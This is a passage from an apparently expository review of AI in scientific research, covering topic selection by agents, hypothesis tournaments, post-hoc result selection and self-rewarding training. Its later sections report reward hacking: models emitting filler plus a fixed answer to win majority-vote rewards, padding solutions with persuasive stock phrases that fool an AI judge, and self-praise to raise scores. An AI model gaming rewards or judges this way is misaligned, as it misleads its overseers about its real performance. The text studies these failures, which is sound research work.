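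Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added the hint about society at the same time, so it isn't clear what the agent would have chosen without either the restriction or the hint. The first run had neither, but it used an earlier model with no selection procedure. That model wrote two questions about mathematics and finished in about 12 minutes, though it had three hours.

In a controlled experiment, someone could run one model 20 times with each version of the sentence, change nothing else, and stop each run once the model had chosen a topic. The runs would be short, since choosing a topic took 33 to 72 minutes in the later runs.

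### Five runs and 77 questions

Fujimura then froze the instructions and reported five consecutive runs. The first was a pilot, which Fujimura included only after three later results were in. The paper discloses this as a deviation from the registered plan. The research area was now a new technology applied to a societal problem.

The agent wrote 77 candidate questions across the five runs, all of them about society or the environment and none about AI. Seventeen were about the environment, 14 about disasters and water, 12 about food and farming, and 7 about health. The other 27 covered transport and welfare, materials, public administration, energy and cultural heritage.

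The agent discarded most candidate questions because it couldn't get the technology or data, there was no public ground truth, the answer followed from a definition, or earlier work was too similar. In the last run, it dropped the second-highest-scoring question, whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, because it couldn't access the software.

Four of the five chosen studies used yearly numerical summaries of satellite images. One was about tree cover, one about Swiss crops and two about American wetlands. The fifth study was about temperature forecasts. The runs had no access to each other, but few recent technologies have both public outputs and public ground truth. The checks made the studies more trustworthy, but they also strongly influenced which questions the agent chose. This is close to the McNamara fallacy, except that the agent recorded its reasons for dropping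 a question.

The critic made 21 to 26 points per run, and the agent adopted most of them. These points improved the comparisons and measurements but never changed which question the agent chose, partly because the agent wasn't allowed to choose or reject a question based on the critic's ranking.

Two other AI models reviewed the finished papers and judged them to be at or near the level of a workshop, which is less selective than a main conference. Their average scores out of 5 were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty, and 2.6 and 2.0 for generality. In 19 of 20 reviews, they called the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. The agent had scored its own questions highly under a selection rule that rewarded novelty, generality and unpredictability, but those scores seem to have been a poor guide to the finished papers. No human ratings are available yet,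 and models may be poor judges of novelty.

### Whether human direction prevents drift

A research system that keeps whatever raises its score tends to refine its current best method instead of testing new ideas. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this drift in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*. One possible remedy is to give the system a person's sense of what is worth knowing. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues built a system meant to avoid drift and ran it with and without a store of one researcher's preferences.

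The research was about a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a room full of obstacles. The score was the robot's success rate across six levels of crowding, with more crowded rooms counting for more. Before each experiment, the system filled in a card with its prediction and the result that would refute it, and it couldn't edit either once the experiment ran. In one version, agents consulted the preference store whenever they had to set a direction, such as what to try next. In the other, they decided from the project description alone. Each version had eleven streams of research.

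| | With the store | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Hypotheses refuted, among completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Score of the best trained controller | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Experiments that adjusted a trained controller during use | 5 | 0 |

Both versions refuted about three quarters of their own hypotheses, and neither returned to polishing. One stream without the store recorded a 2.6-point gain as a refutation because its card had set the threshold at 3. The best trained controller came from the version without the store. The version with the store scored 92.4 by adding a filter to an already trained controller, but the researchers had picked the best of five settings using the same test that produced the score.

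This is evidence against the claim that a research system needs a live source of human preferences to stop it drifting. It doesn't show that human direction is unnecessary, because people designed the cards and the scoring rule, which already contained much of the same researcher's taste. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a version without the cards, so the evidence that the cards prevent drift is a comparison with their earlier system. A different researcher operated each system, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the store from the effect of the operator.

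The store changed the direction of the research. Only the version with the store tried adjusting controllers during use. The store also carried lessons between streams. In the version without it, seven streams separately found the same flaw in their training examples before one acted on it. A shared notebook might have carried those lessons without drawing on anyone's taste. The store's hypotheses held up no more often than the other version's, and some of its bets were the failures that used the most resources in the study.

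A high refutation rate is also only somewhat reassuring. It shows that the system records its failures, but a system that guessed badly would refute even more of its hypotheses. And a system can test its hypotheses honestly while spending all its time on questions that matter little to anyone.

### Twelve models, similar hypotheses

If one model's choices are narrow, asking several models seems like a sensible precaution. In an experiment they call the "hypothesis hivemind", Bisht and colleagues measured how much variety this adds. They used 12 models from four companies and 102 papers, 50 on AI for materials science and 52 on biology.

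In the first task, a model read a description of a paper's experiments and inferred the hypothesis behind them, so the answers should agree. In the second, it read the whole paper and proposed a new hypothesis, so the answers should vary. Each model did each task ten times per paper, producing 24,480 hypotheses. Another model turned every hypothesis into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, and is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

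| New hypotheses compared | Materials | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Models from different companies, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

When models inferred the existing hypothesis, the similarity between hypotheses from different companies' models was 0.77 for materials and 0.81 for biology. New hypotheses were therefore more varied, but switching to another company's model added little variety.

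Bisht and colleagues also calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. Ten identical hypotheses would score 1, and ten with nothing in common would score 10. Ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9 for materials and 2.6 for biology, while one hypothesis from each of ten models scored 3.6 and 3.1. Using nine more models therefore added less than one distinct hypothesis in each field, although even ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored only 6.5 for materials and 7.4 for biology.

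The proposed explanation is that developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer familiar answers. The experiment can't test this because it included no models from before that training. It also had no human comparison, and ten biologists might propose similar next steps too, especially if they had to write one sentence about a gap in the same paper, as the prompt required. Embeddings also depend heavily on subject matter, so two hypotheses that predict opposite effects of the same drug could have similar embeddings.

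These doubts are about how much of the similarity is specific to AI. They matter less to someone using models for triage, because if models tend to give similar answers anyway, the same recommendation from five of them is much weaker evidence than five independent recommendations.

### Ranking hypotheses by tournament

Google's AI co-scientist generates many hypotheses and has to choose among them before anyone runs an experiment. A scientist describes a research goal, and agents built on a language model propose, criticise and revise hypotheses. A model then compares the hypotheses in pairs in what Google DeepMind (2026) calls an "idea tournament" and picks each winner, in some cases after a simulated scientific debate.

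The ratings follow the Elo system, which comes from chess. When hypothesis A meets hypothesis B,

A's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A's new rating = A's old rating + K × (result − A's expected score).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. With K at 32, if two hypotheses both start at 1,200, the winner goes to 1,216 and the loser to 1,184. A hypothesis rated 1,200 that beats one rated 1,400 gains about 24 points, because its win was less likely.

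Models that score ideas one at a time often give nearly all of them the same mediocre rating, according to *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026). Comparing ideas in pairs avoids this problem, but the resulting Elo ratings are only relative, so the best idea in a poor batch still ranks first.

The order of the matches can also determine which hypothesis wins. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that models' preferences can be circular. Suppose a judge prefers hypothesis A to B, B to C, and C to A. If all three start with equal ratings and each pair meets once, the winner of the last match finishes first.

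The co-scientist's judges compare hypotheses on qualities such as plausibility, novelty and testability. The judges are language models that can't observe whether a hypothesis is true, so they favour the one with the more persuasive written case. The system also summarises what winners and losers had in common and passes this to the agents that write the next hypotheses. This feedback should improve the hypotheses if the judging is good, but it also steers the agents to produce hypotheses that the judges favour, which makes the process subject to Goodhart's law.

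AI judges are particularly weak at rating novelty. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, one judging model gave AI-written hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and scientists' own hypotheses 4.36, and another gave 7.30 and 6.20. The scientists' own ratings did not support the difference. A tournament that mixes hypotheses from both sources may therefore give the AI-written ones an unearned advantage.

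Khosrowi describes a successful test of the co-scientist, in which researchers at Imperial College London asked it how a certain kind of gene transfer between bacteria works. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched the answer they had already confirmed in unpublished experiments. This shows that the ranking can put a correct answer first, though people had chosen the question and already knew it had an interesting answer. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the developers stress that a scientist would always be in the loop. However, a scientist who reads only the top of the list still depends on the tournament to judge the other hypotheses.

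*CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a newer biology system that ranks hypotheses and tests them by itself. Its judge compares hypotheses on fit with the research goal, scientific quality, how specific the proposed mechanism is, and novelty together with testability. None of these criteria covers how many patients would benefit, unless the research goal includes it. The system checks only the top four hypotheses in each round against patient data, so, as with Glasswing's unreviewed candidates, there is almost no information about whether it ranked the rest wrongly. Also testing one randomly chosen lower-ranked hypothesis in each round would help.

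### Choosing results after the fact

AI systems also choose among results once the experiments are finished. Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit a method to the training data, compare methods on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. If they use the test data to pick the winner, the winner's score will be too high. Suppose every method is right 70% of the time, and chance typically moves a test score by 2 points. The best of five methods will score about 72.3% on average, and the best of a hundred about 75%.

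Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that run machine-learning studies and write papers about them. They took five studies from each of 20 projects, choosing studies that ranked in the same order by training, validation and test score. They then inverted the test scores, so that the study with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They had each system pick the most promising study in 200 trials with the original scores and 200 with the inverted ones.

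| Study picked | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, inverted | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have influenced the choice. This can happen without any intent to deceive. The test score is the most trustworthy number for a single study unless someone uses it to choose between studies. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system trained on the test data or deliberately reported flattering measures.

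Some of the systems' other choices were arbitrary. When Agent Laboratory had to choose four of 20 sets of test problems, it took the first four on the list in 82% of its selections, so list position became an unintended criterion. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see the best previous scores, and 18% of the time when it couldn't.

These systems used models from 2025 or earlier, but Fujimura's last run had a similar problem. The agent had planned a control using scrambled satellite data, and the scrambled data changed the results about as much as the real data did. The draft's abstract still reported the improvement. The reviewer noticed because it had the records, and the agent then wrote that it had not established an improvement.

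Access to records also helped in a separate test by Luo and colleagues. A model checking AI-written research for four kinds of flaw was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is no better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, but it still missed a third of the cases where a system had chosen its results after the fact.

### How predicting research steers it

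Some systems are designed to predict which research will succeed or attract attention. Khosrowi argues that such a system also steers research if people act on its predictions. Economic forecasts can also influence the outcomes they predict. If a forecaster predicts that a bank will run short of money, customers may withdraw their savings and cause the shortage. Researchers who read that a topic is promising may move into it, or avoid it because they expect too much competition.

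Khosrowi distinguishes five effects an AI system can have on research, depending on what researchers would have done without the system and whether the work is worth doing. Acceleration means discoveries people would have made anyway come sooner. Expansion means researchers take up worthwhile questions they would otherwise have missed, and misdirection means they take up poor ones. Foreclosure means they give up worthwhile questions they would otherwise have pursued, and prevention means they give up poor ones.

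Developers usually test an AI system on past research, by asking it to predict papers that scientists later published. Success shows that the system has learned something about how scientists choose topics, but those choices depend on funding and personal connections as well as on a topic's merit. A system can therefore predict correctly that a topic will attract researchers even if the topic isn't worth their time.

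Once people use the system, its accuracy is even harder to interpret. Suppose it lists 100 topics, and researchers would have taken up 30 of them anyway. If a funder circulates the list and researchers take up 60, the system's accuracy has doubled even though the topics are the same. The extra 30 could be excellent, or they could have displaced better ones.

Famous professors and funding agencies steer research too, but Khosrowi argues that automation spreads the same biases much more widely. The hivemind result gives his argument some support, because researchers who switch to a rival model may get similar suggestions. The narrowing of topics that Hao and colleagues found is also consistent with it, though the narrowing has other possible explanations.

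Khosrowi goes further, saying there is too little evidence to favour either more or less use of these systems. That claim seems too strong for suggestions that people can test. If a laboratory makes ten recommended materials and none has the predicted property, that is evidence of misdirection. Foreclosure is much harder to detect, because the evidence would be work that nobody did.

### An experiment that could separate the effects

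Khosrowi calls for simulations and experiments. A simulation would be inexpensive, but its result would depend on the programmer's assumptions about how researchers respond to advice, and that response is the main uncertainty. A randomised trial could measure it.

Suppose a funder recruits 60 small research fields. Every group writes down the questions it plans to pursue, an AI system writes and ranks suggestions for every field, and the funder seals both lists. The funder then shows 20 randomly chosen fields their suggestions in ranked order, and another 20 theirs in random order. The last 20 see nothing. The funder has to randomise whole fields because groups in the same field talk and compete, so the suggestions would soon spread between them.

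Reviewers who don't know where a question came from then judge whether it was worth pursuing. After a few years, the funder compares the fields that received the ranking with those that received nothing.

| Effect | What groups that saw the ranking would do |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | Finish questions that were on both lists sooner |
| Expansion | Take up more worthwhile questions that were only on the system's list |
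| Misdirection | Take up more poor questions that were only on the system's list |
| Foreclosure | Drop more worthwhile questions that were only on their own list |
| Prevention | Drop more poor questions that were only on their own list |

Fields where researchers saw none of the system's suggestions also show how well it predicts which ideas they will pursue when it can't influence them. If those researchers pursue 30% of the suggestions on their own, and researchers who saw the ranking pursue 50%, the 20-point difference is the effect of seeing the ranking. Fields where researchers saw the suggestions in random order show how much of that effect comes from the system's criteria and how much from having more ideas to choose from.

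The hardest part is judging which questions were worthwhile. In the grant study by Thelwall and colleagues, two outside reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.24. Averaging the scores of ten reviewers per question would raise the reliability to about 0.76, by the standard formula for independent ratings. But averaging wouldn't remove a bias that all the reviewers share, and language models used as reviewers could favour the system's own suggestions.

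The funder should also pay for research on a random sample of the dropped questions, since otherwise there would be only opinion to judge them by. Even then, a trial lasting a few years would provide little evidence about slow harms, and developers would probably have replaced the system before the trial ended.

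## Why models that reward themselves amplify their first judgements

Google's AI co-scientist feeds the results of its idea tournament back only as written notes, whereas training a model on its own verdicts changes the model itself. The verdicts then act as a self-generated reward, a training signal that a model derives from its own judgements or confidence. Developers are interested in this because checked answers are expensive, and nobody has them for the hardest problems. But if the verdicts are about which findings matter, training could turn a slight initial preference into a fixed criterion.

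### The loop

The model answers a question several times and scores its own answers. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model moves on to the next question. The score can be a grade the model gives the answer, a measure of its confidence while writing it, or whether the answer agrees with the majority of its answers to that question.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They had Meta's Llama 2 70B grade its own answers over three rounds of training. The model got better at following instructions and at grading, and it overtook Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which another language model picks the better answer. Three rounds are too few to show whether such gains last, and a model trained to score well with one AI judge may score well with another for the same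 bad reasons. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that these early methods did poorly on mathematics.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a majority vote among its own answers to set the reward. The model answered each problem 32 times. Every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1 and the others earned 0, whether or not the most common answer was correct. At its best, the trained model was about twice as accurate on new competition problems as before training. With two of the three sets of training problems, it did about as well as a copy trained on the true answers.

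The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the reward shot up. The model was now writing more or less random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns a perfect score because 32 identical answers always agree. It is a clear case of Goodhart's law, with agreement as the proxy for being right. The same thing happened with one of the easier sets when training ran longer.

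### How a slight lean hardens

The smallest version of the loop has two possible answers and three samples. Let p be the chance that the model gives the first answer. Under the simplest training rule, rewarding the first answer raises its log-odds, ln[p/(1−p)], in proportion to 1−p, and rewarding the second answer lowers them in proportion to p.

Take any one of the three samples. With chance p it is the first answer, and it then earns a reward unless both of the other samples are the second answer, which has a chance of (1−p)². With chance 1−p it is the second answer, and it earns a reward unless both of the others are the first, which has a chance of p². The average push on the log-odds is therefore

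F = p(1−p)[1 − (1−p)²] − (1−p)p[1 − p²] = p(1−p)(2p−1).

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calls F the drift.

| Chance of the first answer, p | Drift, F |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.048 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | +0.048 |
| 0.79 | +0.096 (the maximum) |
| 0.90 | +0.072 |
| 0.99 | +0.010 |

A model that starts with a 0.6 probability of giving the first answer drifts towards always giving it, and one that starts at 0.4 drifts towards never giving it. The formula does not depend on which answer is right. A model that starts at exactly 0.5 will also drift, because the first few votes will happen to favour one answer.

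These are averages, and luck can reverse a slight lean early in training. With three samples, an answer that the model gives 60% of the time still loses about 35% of the votes. Larger samples make such losses rarer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse the case where the sample is large enough for the majority answer to stay the same during training. (RLVR means training by reward on problems with checkable answers.) If each round of training ran to completion, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a constant. If that constant were 2, an answer with a 60% chance would go to 75%, 86%, 92% and 96% in four rounds. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but the answer's probability still approaches 100%.

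### Sharpening

This process is called sharpening, training that makes a model more certain of what it already tended to answer. The term comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. In their definition, a fully sharpened model responds to each prompt x with

the answer y that has the highest r(y | x),

where r is the original model's own score for the answer. In the simplest version, r is the logarithm of the probability that the original model would write y.

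Sharpening can't add information that the model lacks, but it can still make the model better, because models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Calculating how likely a model is to write a given text is easy, but finding the text it is most likely to write can be practically impossible. Huang and colleagues had seven models write 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one. On six sets of tasks, this was often more accurate than the usual shortcut of choosing the most likely word at each step.

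Sharpening helps when a model tends to be more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, as is often the case in school mathematics. When the model is confidently wrong, the same training makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

### Rise and fall

He and colleagues showed that rewards based on confidence also sharpen a model. They then trained a small Qwen model on the DAPO problems with five different self-generated rewards. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five, though the pattern differed between rewards.

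| Reward | What happened later in training |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty (how strongly the model favours some next words over others) | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short, because every extra word lowers the probability |
| Low uncertainty, averaged over the answer (two versions) | Answers filled up with repeated text |

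When He and colleagues tuned four settings for each reward, nearly every combination still failed eventually. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps. The choice of model made a large difference, however. With majority voting, one Llama model failed within 40 steps, while a Qwen model already trained to reason showed no collapse during the run.

They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, to see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's first preference. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. But training on a problem the model kept getting wrong could correct its answer to a different problem where its more confident attempts were right. This helps explain the early gains, since a model can improve on a test without learning the answers to its training problems.

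The most surprising result is that training became less stable with more data, which usually makes it safer. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training was stable with up to 128 problems, but with 512 or more it led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random starting points, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

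### Why many problems end up with one answer

Sharpening by itself would make a model certain of a different answer to each problem. It doesn't explain why the model ends up giving the same answer to all of them. Ding's explanation is that the problems share the model's parameters. In a simplified model, the log-odds for problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all the problems, and λ is how strongly v affects each one. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

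Suppose the model leans towards the first answer on one problem and equally strongly towards the second answer on another. The two drifts cancel, so v does not change. Then suppose random variation shifts the model slightly towards the first answer on both problems.

| Model's confidence | Chance of first answer on each problem | Drifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.60 and 0.40 | +0.048 and −0.048 | 0 |
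| Unsure, after the nudge | 0.62 and 0.42 | +0.057 and −0.039 | +0.018 |
| Confident | 0.90 and 0.10 | +0.072 and −0.072 | 0 |
| Confident, after the nudge | 0.91 and 0.11 | +0.067 and −0.076 | −0.009 |

The nudge grows if the model is unsure, because it creates a further push in the same direction, but dies out if the model is confident, because the push then opposes it. The switch from growing to dying out happens where the drift is largest, when the model gives its preferred answer about 79% of the time.

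The outcome depends on a race. Each problem is hardening its own answer, and once the model is past 79% on most of them, the common nudge stops growing. But with N problems, each uᵢ gets only one Nth of the training, so this takes longer the more problems there are. The common part v gets a signal from every problem, and the nudge grows at the same speed however many there are. With enough problems the nudge wins and flips those that leaned the other way. The number at which this happens is roughly

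critical N = ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ² × ln[F*/F(a)]).

δ is the size of the initial chance nudge, and a is the model's initial confidence in its preferred answer, in log-odds. F(a) is the drift at that confidence, F* is the maximum drift, 0.096, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose λ is 0.2, δ is 0.01 and a is 0.5. That value of a means the model gives its preferred answer about 62% of the time. Then F(a) is 0.0576, ln[F*/F(a)] is 0.514 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so the critical number is 4.6 ÷ (0.04 × 0.514), or about 224 problems. With λ at 0.1, it would be about 900. If λ stayed at 0.2 but the model started at 75% instead of 62%, it would be about 4,400.

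The formula leaves out a constant and requires a guess for δ, so Ding also ran simulations. In these, collapse began when λ² × N × ln[F*/F(a)] reached about 2.6, which lowers the figure in the first example from 224 to about 126. The new figure is close to the range He and colleagues found, but only by coincidence, because 0.2 is an arbitrary choice of λ and Ding didn't test any pretrained language model.

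The explanation has some experimental support. Ding trained a small network to say which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum, rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority. A version built so that no common push could move all its answers the same way never collapsed, but it collapsed when Ding put a common push back in. However, the best method for forecasting which networks would collapse was right only 71% of the time, no better than predicting collapse every time.

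Ding also tried to fix this by adding a bonus for using both answers equally often across the problems. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance. Its answers were balanced and confident, but they followed a pattern unrelated to the task.

### The case for self-reward

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most optimistic theoretical account. It proves that, under certain assumptions, repeated self-reward makes a model settle on its own favourite answers. The chance that the model has not settled falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per round, and the effect of a poor start fades exponentially with the number of rounds.

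A "poor start" here means that the model is unsure of its answers. Fu and colleagues measure this by dividing 1 by the probability the model gives its favourite answer to each question, then averaging the results. This gives 2 for a model that always puts 50% on its favourite and 100 for one that always puts 1% on it. A model that was certain of a wrong answer to every question would score close to 1, the best possible value. Fu and colleagues say the early rounds aren't meant to fit any true preference outside the model. The theorem is about the model becoming stable, which is useful if its favourite answers are mostly good.

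Results from small training sets are more reassuring in practice. In test-time training, a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. He et al. did this with 40 competition problems, and accuracy rose and stayed up. Shafayat et al. also saw no collapse. They suggest that the model soon gives the same answer each time it tries a question, and that further training then has no effect.

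He and his colleagues also picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on them still improved the model's results on other tests, but its answers to those 32 problems stayed wrong. That doesn't matter much to someone who wants a generally better model, but it would to someone who needed those 32 answers.

Other researchers take the majority vote from a different source. Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority answers, recorded before training, and this kept training stable with similar accuracy. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reworded each question and rewarded the model for matching its majority answer to the other wording. In another version, a slowly updated copy of the model supplied the answers. Both versions were more stable than ordinary self-reward. On one set of school problems, a model trained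 with rewording scored 93.7%, compared with 87.3% for training on true answers, but training on true answers was slightly better on three harder sets. Rewording can expose answers that depend on how a question is phrased, but not mistakes the model makes under every phrasing.

Another option is to reward unusual answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) found that a large enough bonus for rare answers prevented collapse on a set of mathematics problems and kept more correct answers among the samples, but the model became less accurate when giving a single answer. They also proved that a method that treats all answers alike preserves their order. Such a method can preserve a correct minority answer but never move it into first place, so someone still has to recognise that it is correct.

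### Checks from outside the model

Self-reward works best when something independent of the model's opinion determines the score, such as a compiler or a proof checker, which doesn't become easier to fool as the model improves. He and colleagues tested a milder version in which the model checked its own solutions to puzzles. Each puzzle required combining given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to do but easy to check, so the model could judge its answers reliably. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model found ways to exploit them, and then recovered, while the share of puzzles it really solved kept rising.

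In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems using its own judgements as the reward. The model read each of its solutions and estimated the probability of answering "yes" to "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of that probability. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the true answers.

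With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and the judge accepted them. Using a panel of four judges, three of them separate models that didn't change during training, made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the drop in accuracy. Fixed judges therefore gave less protection than the answers that Shafayat and colleagues recorded in advance, probably because a model can learn to persuade a judge but can't change a recorded answer.

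Showing the judge the true answers to a few of the problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers for 10% of the prompts, and slipped only slightly when it had them for 1%.

The logarithm may partly explain why so few known answers were enough. Suppose a stock phrase raises the judge's probability of "yes" for a wrong answer from 80% to 99%. This adds about 0.2 to the reward. If the judge has seen the true answer and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.1%, the reward is −6.9. One exposed mistake therefore cancels the gain from about 32 successful bluffs. When the judge knows one answer in ten, there are only nine chances to bluff for each answer it knows, so bluffing lowers the total reward. When it knows one in a hundred, there are 99 chances, and bluffing might raise the total. These probabilities are invented, but they fit the pattern of the results.

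Known answers can also help even when the model doesn't train on them. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems with their true answers and used them only to see when accuracy peaked. Stopping training at that point kept nearly all the gains, though the reward remained as easy to exploit as before.

### Importance has no answer key

Nearly all of this evidence of collapse comes from problems with known answers, because researchers needed those answers to detect the drop in accuracy. The paper by He and colleagues explicitly excludes the general kind of self-reward that Yuan and colleagues introduced. No study described here trained a model on its own judgements of how important findings are, so applying these results to triage is an inference.

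Part of the inference is fairly safe, because the drift can be derived for any repeated choice settled by a vote, whether or not there is a correct answer. Suppose a model has to say whether a flaw in a program that only small clinics use is major or minor, and it says "minor" 60% of the time. A reviewer who asks ten times will probably get a split answer and see that the model is unsure. After enough training on its own majority, the model will say "minor" all ten times. It will have learned nothing about the clinics, and the reviewer will have lost the main sign of doubt. A measure of agreement like the one in CHNRI, applied to the model's repeated answers, would show much higher agreement than before the training.

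Ratings of importance may also be more exposed to the common push that Ding describes. Mathematics problems have many different answers, so a model would need a strange habit to answer them all alike. In triage, every finding gets one of the same few labels, so a model can easily learn to rate everything "high". Glasswing's model, for instance, rated findings severe much more often than maintainers did. Nothing published suggests that self-reward caused this, but it shows that a lopsided scale can be in use for months before anyone compares its ratings with those from another scale.

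Collapse would also be harder to notice when a model rates importance. In the mathematics experiments, accuracy fell as the reward rose. Importance usually has no measure of accuracy, so a developer would see only the rising reward. Someone would notice if every finding got the same rating, but requiring the model to put no more than a tenth of its findings in the top category would not reliably catch subtler failures. Ding's balanced network would have passed a test of that kind even though its answers were no better than chance.

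Studies show that reward hacking also happens in open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. In *EvoRS* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues trained models on creative writing and role-play and found that even a comprehensive reward system became unreliable if it stayed fixed during training. They therefore revise the scoring as training goes on. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learning to predict how software environments respond raised its score by praising its own output, so its developers based part of the reward on rules that praise couldn't influence. *OPERA* (2026) steadies training by combining a self-generated reward for creative writing with mathematics problems that have known answers.

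AI judges are part of the problem because they can be misled. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) calls evaluation the central challenge for self-training where nobody can verify the answers, and tests whether length, formatting and tone mislead AI judges. Giving the judges a rubric, a written list of criteria, made every group of models harder to mislead. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), the model writes its own rubrics, looks for ways to exploit each one, and repairs them before training begins.

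These tasks are closer to judging importance than mathematics is. But a reader can tell fairly quickly whether a story is good, while it may take twenty years to learn whether a finding was important.

That delay also makes it hard to find known answers to use as anchors. The best candidates are old findings with known outcomes, such as software flaws that attackers later used or hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. A developer could hide those outcomes, use self-reward to train a model to rank the findings, and compare its ranking with the outcomes every hundred steps. This would show whether judgements of importance rise and fall as mathematics scores do. But the outcomes of fast harms become known first, so a model anchored to known outcomes could learn to rank slow harms last.

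The figures of 1% and 10% may not carry over either. Checking one sum is much like checking another, so a few known answers can keep a model's judgements accurate on all of them. But knowing how serious one software flaw turned out to be is little help in judging the value of a hypothesis about ageing. A developer would probably need anchors for each kind of finding, and for many kinds the only ones available are people's ratings. Ratings are less reliable than true answers, as the low agreement between grant reviewers suggests, and somebody has to decide whose ratings to use.

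## How to tell improved criteria from drift when a model rewrites them

Another weakness of using people's ratings as anchors is that people change their criteria while they rate. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products on language models grade a model's attempts to pick out the people, companies and other named things in 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs good or bad, and chose criteria that software would apply to the rest.

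Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of mistakes they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output in which the model had picked out anything other than a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Several participants went back to change earlier grades. One instead twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

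Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing the outputs. A study of nine people doing one task can't show how common drift is, but it is hard to write a criterion for a mistake you haven't imagined. So a change in criteria doesn't prove that something has gone wrong. The added criteria look like improvements. The proper-noun rule is harder to judge, because the participants may have realised it was too strict, or may have relaxed it to match what the model could do.

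### Why training systems let rubrics change

When developers train a model with a rubric, the reward is usually a weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets. A common training method then compares several answers to the same question:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight answers in a group meet a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and to the average, so it doesn't affect the advantages. Researchers call such a criterion saturated. If every criterion is saturated, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

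Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained one model to write both answers and rubrics, switching between the two on a fixed schedule. They measured how often all the answers to a test question got identical rewards. This happened on 27 to 32% of questions at checkpoints up to step 800, and on 44% by step 1,000.

When a rubric gives different answers the same reward, the rubric may be at fault, or the answers may be nearly identical. Chen and colleagues therefore check how much the answers differ in wording and meaning. If they differ but the rewards barely do, the system stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trains the model to write rubrics that separate them. The model gets less reward for a new rubric that reverses their stored order. This guards against sudden reversals, but the stored order may be close to arbitrary,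 because the old rubric gave the two answers nearly the same score.

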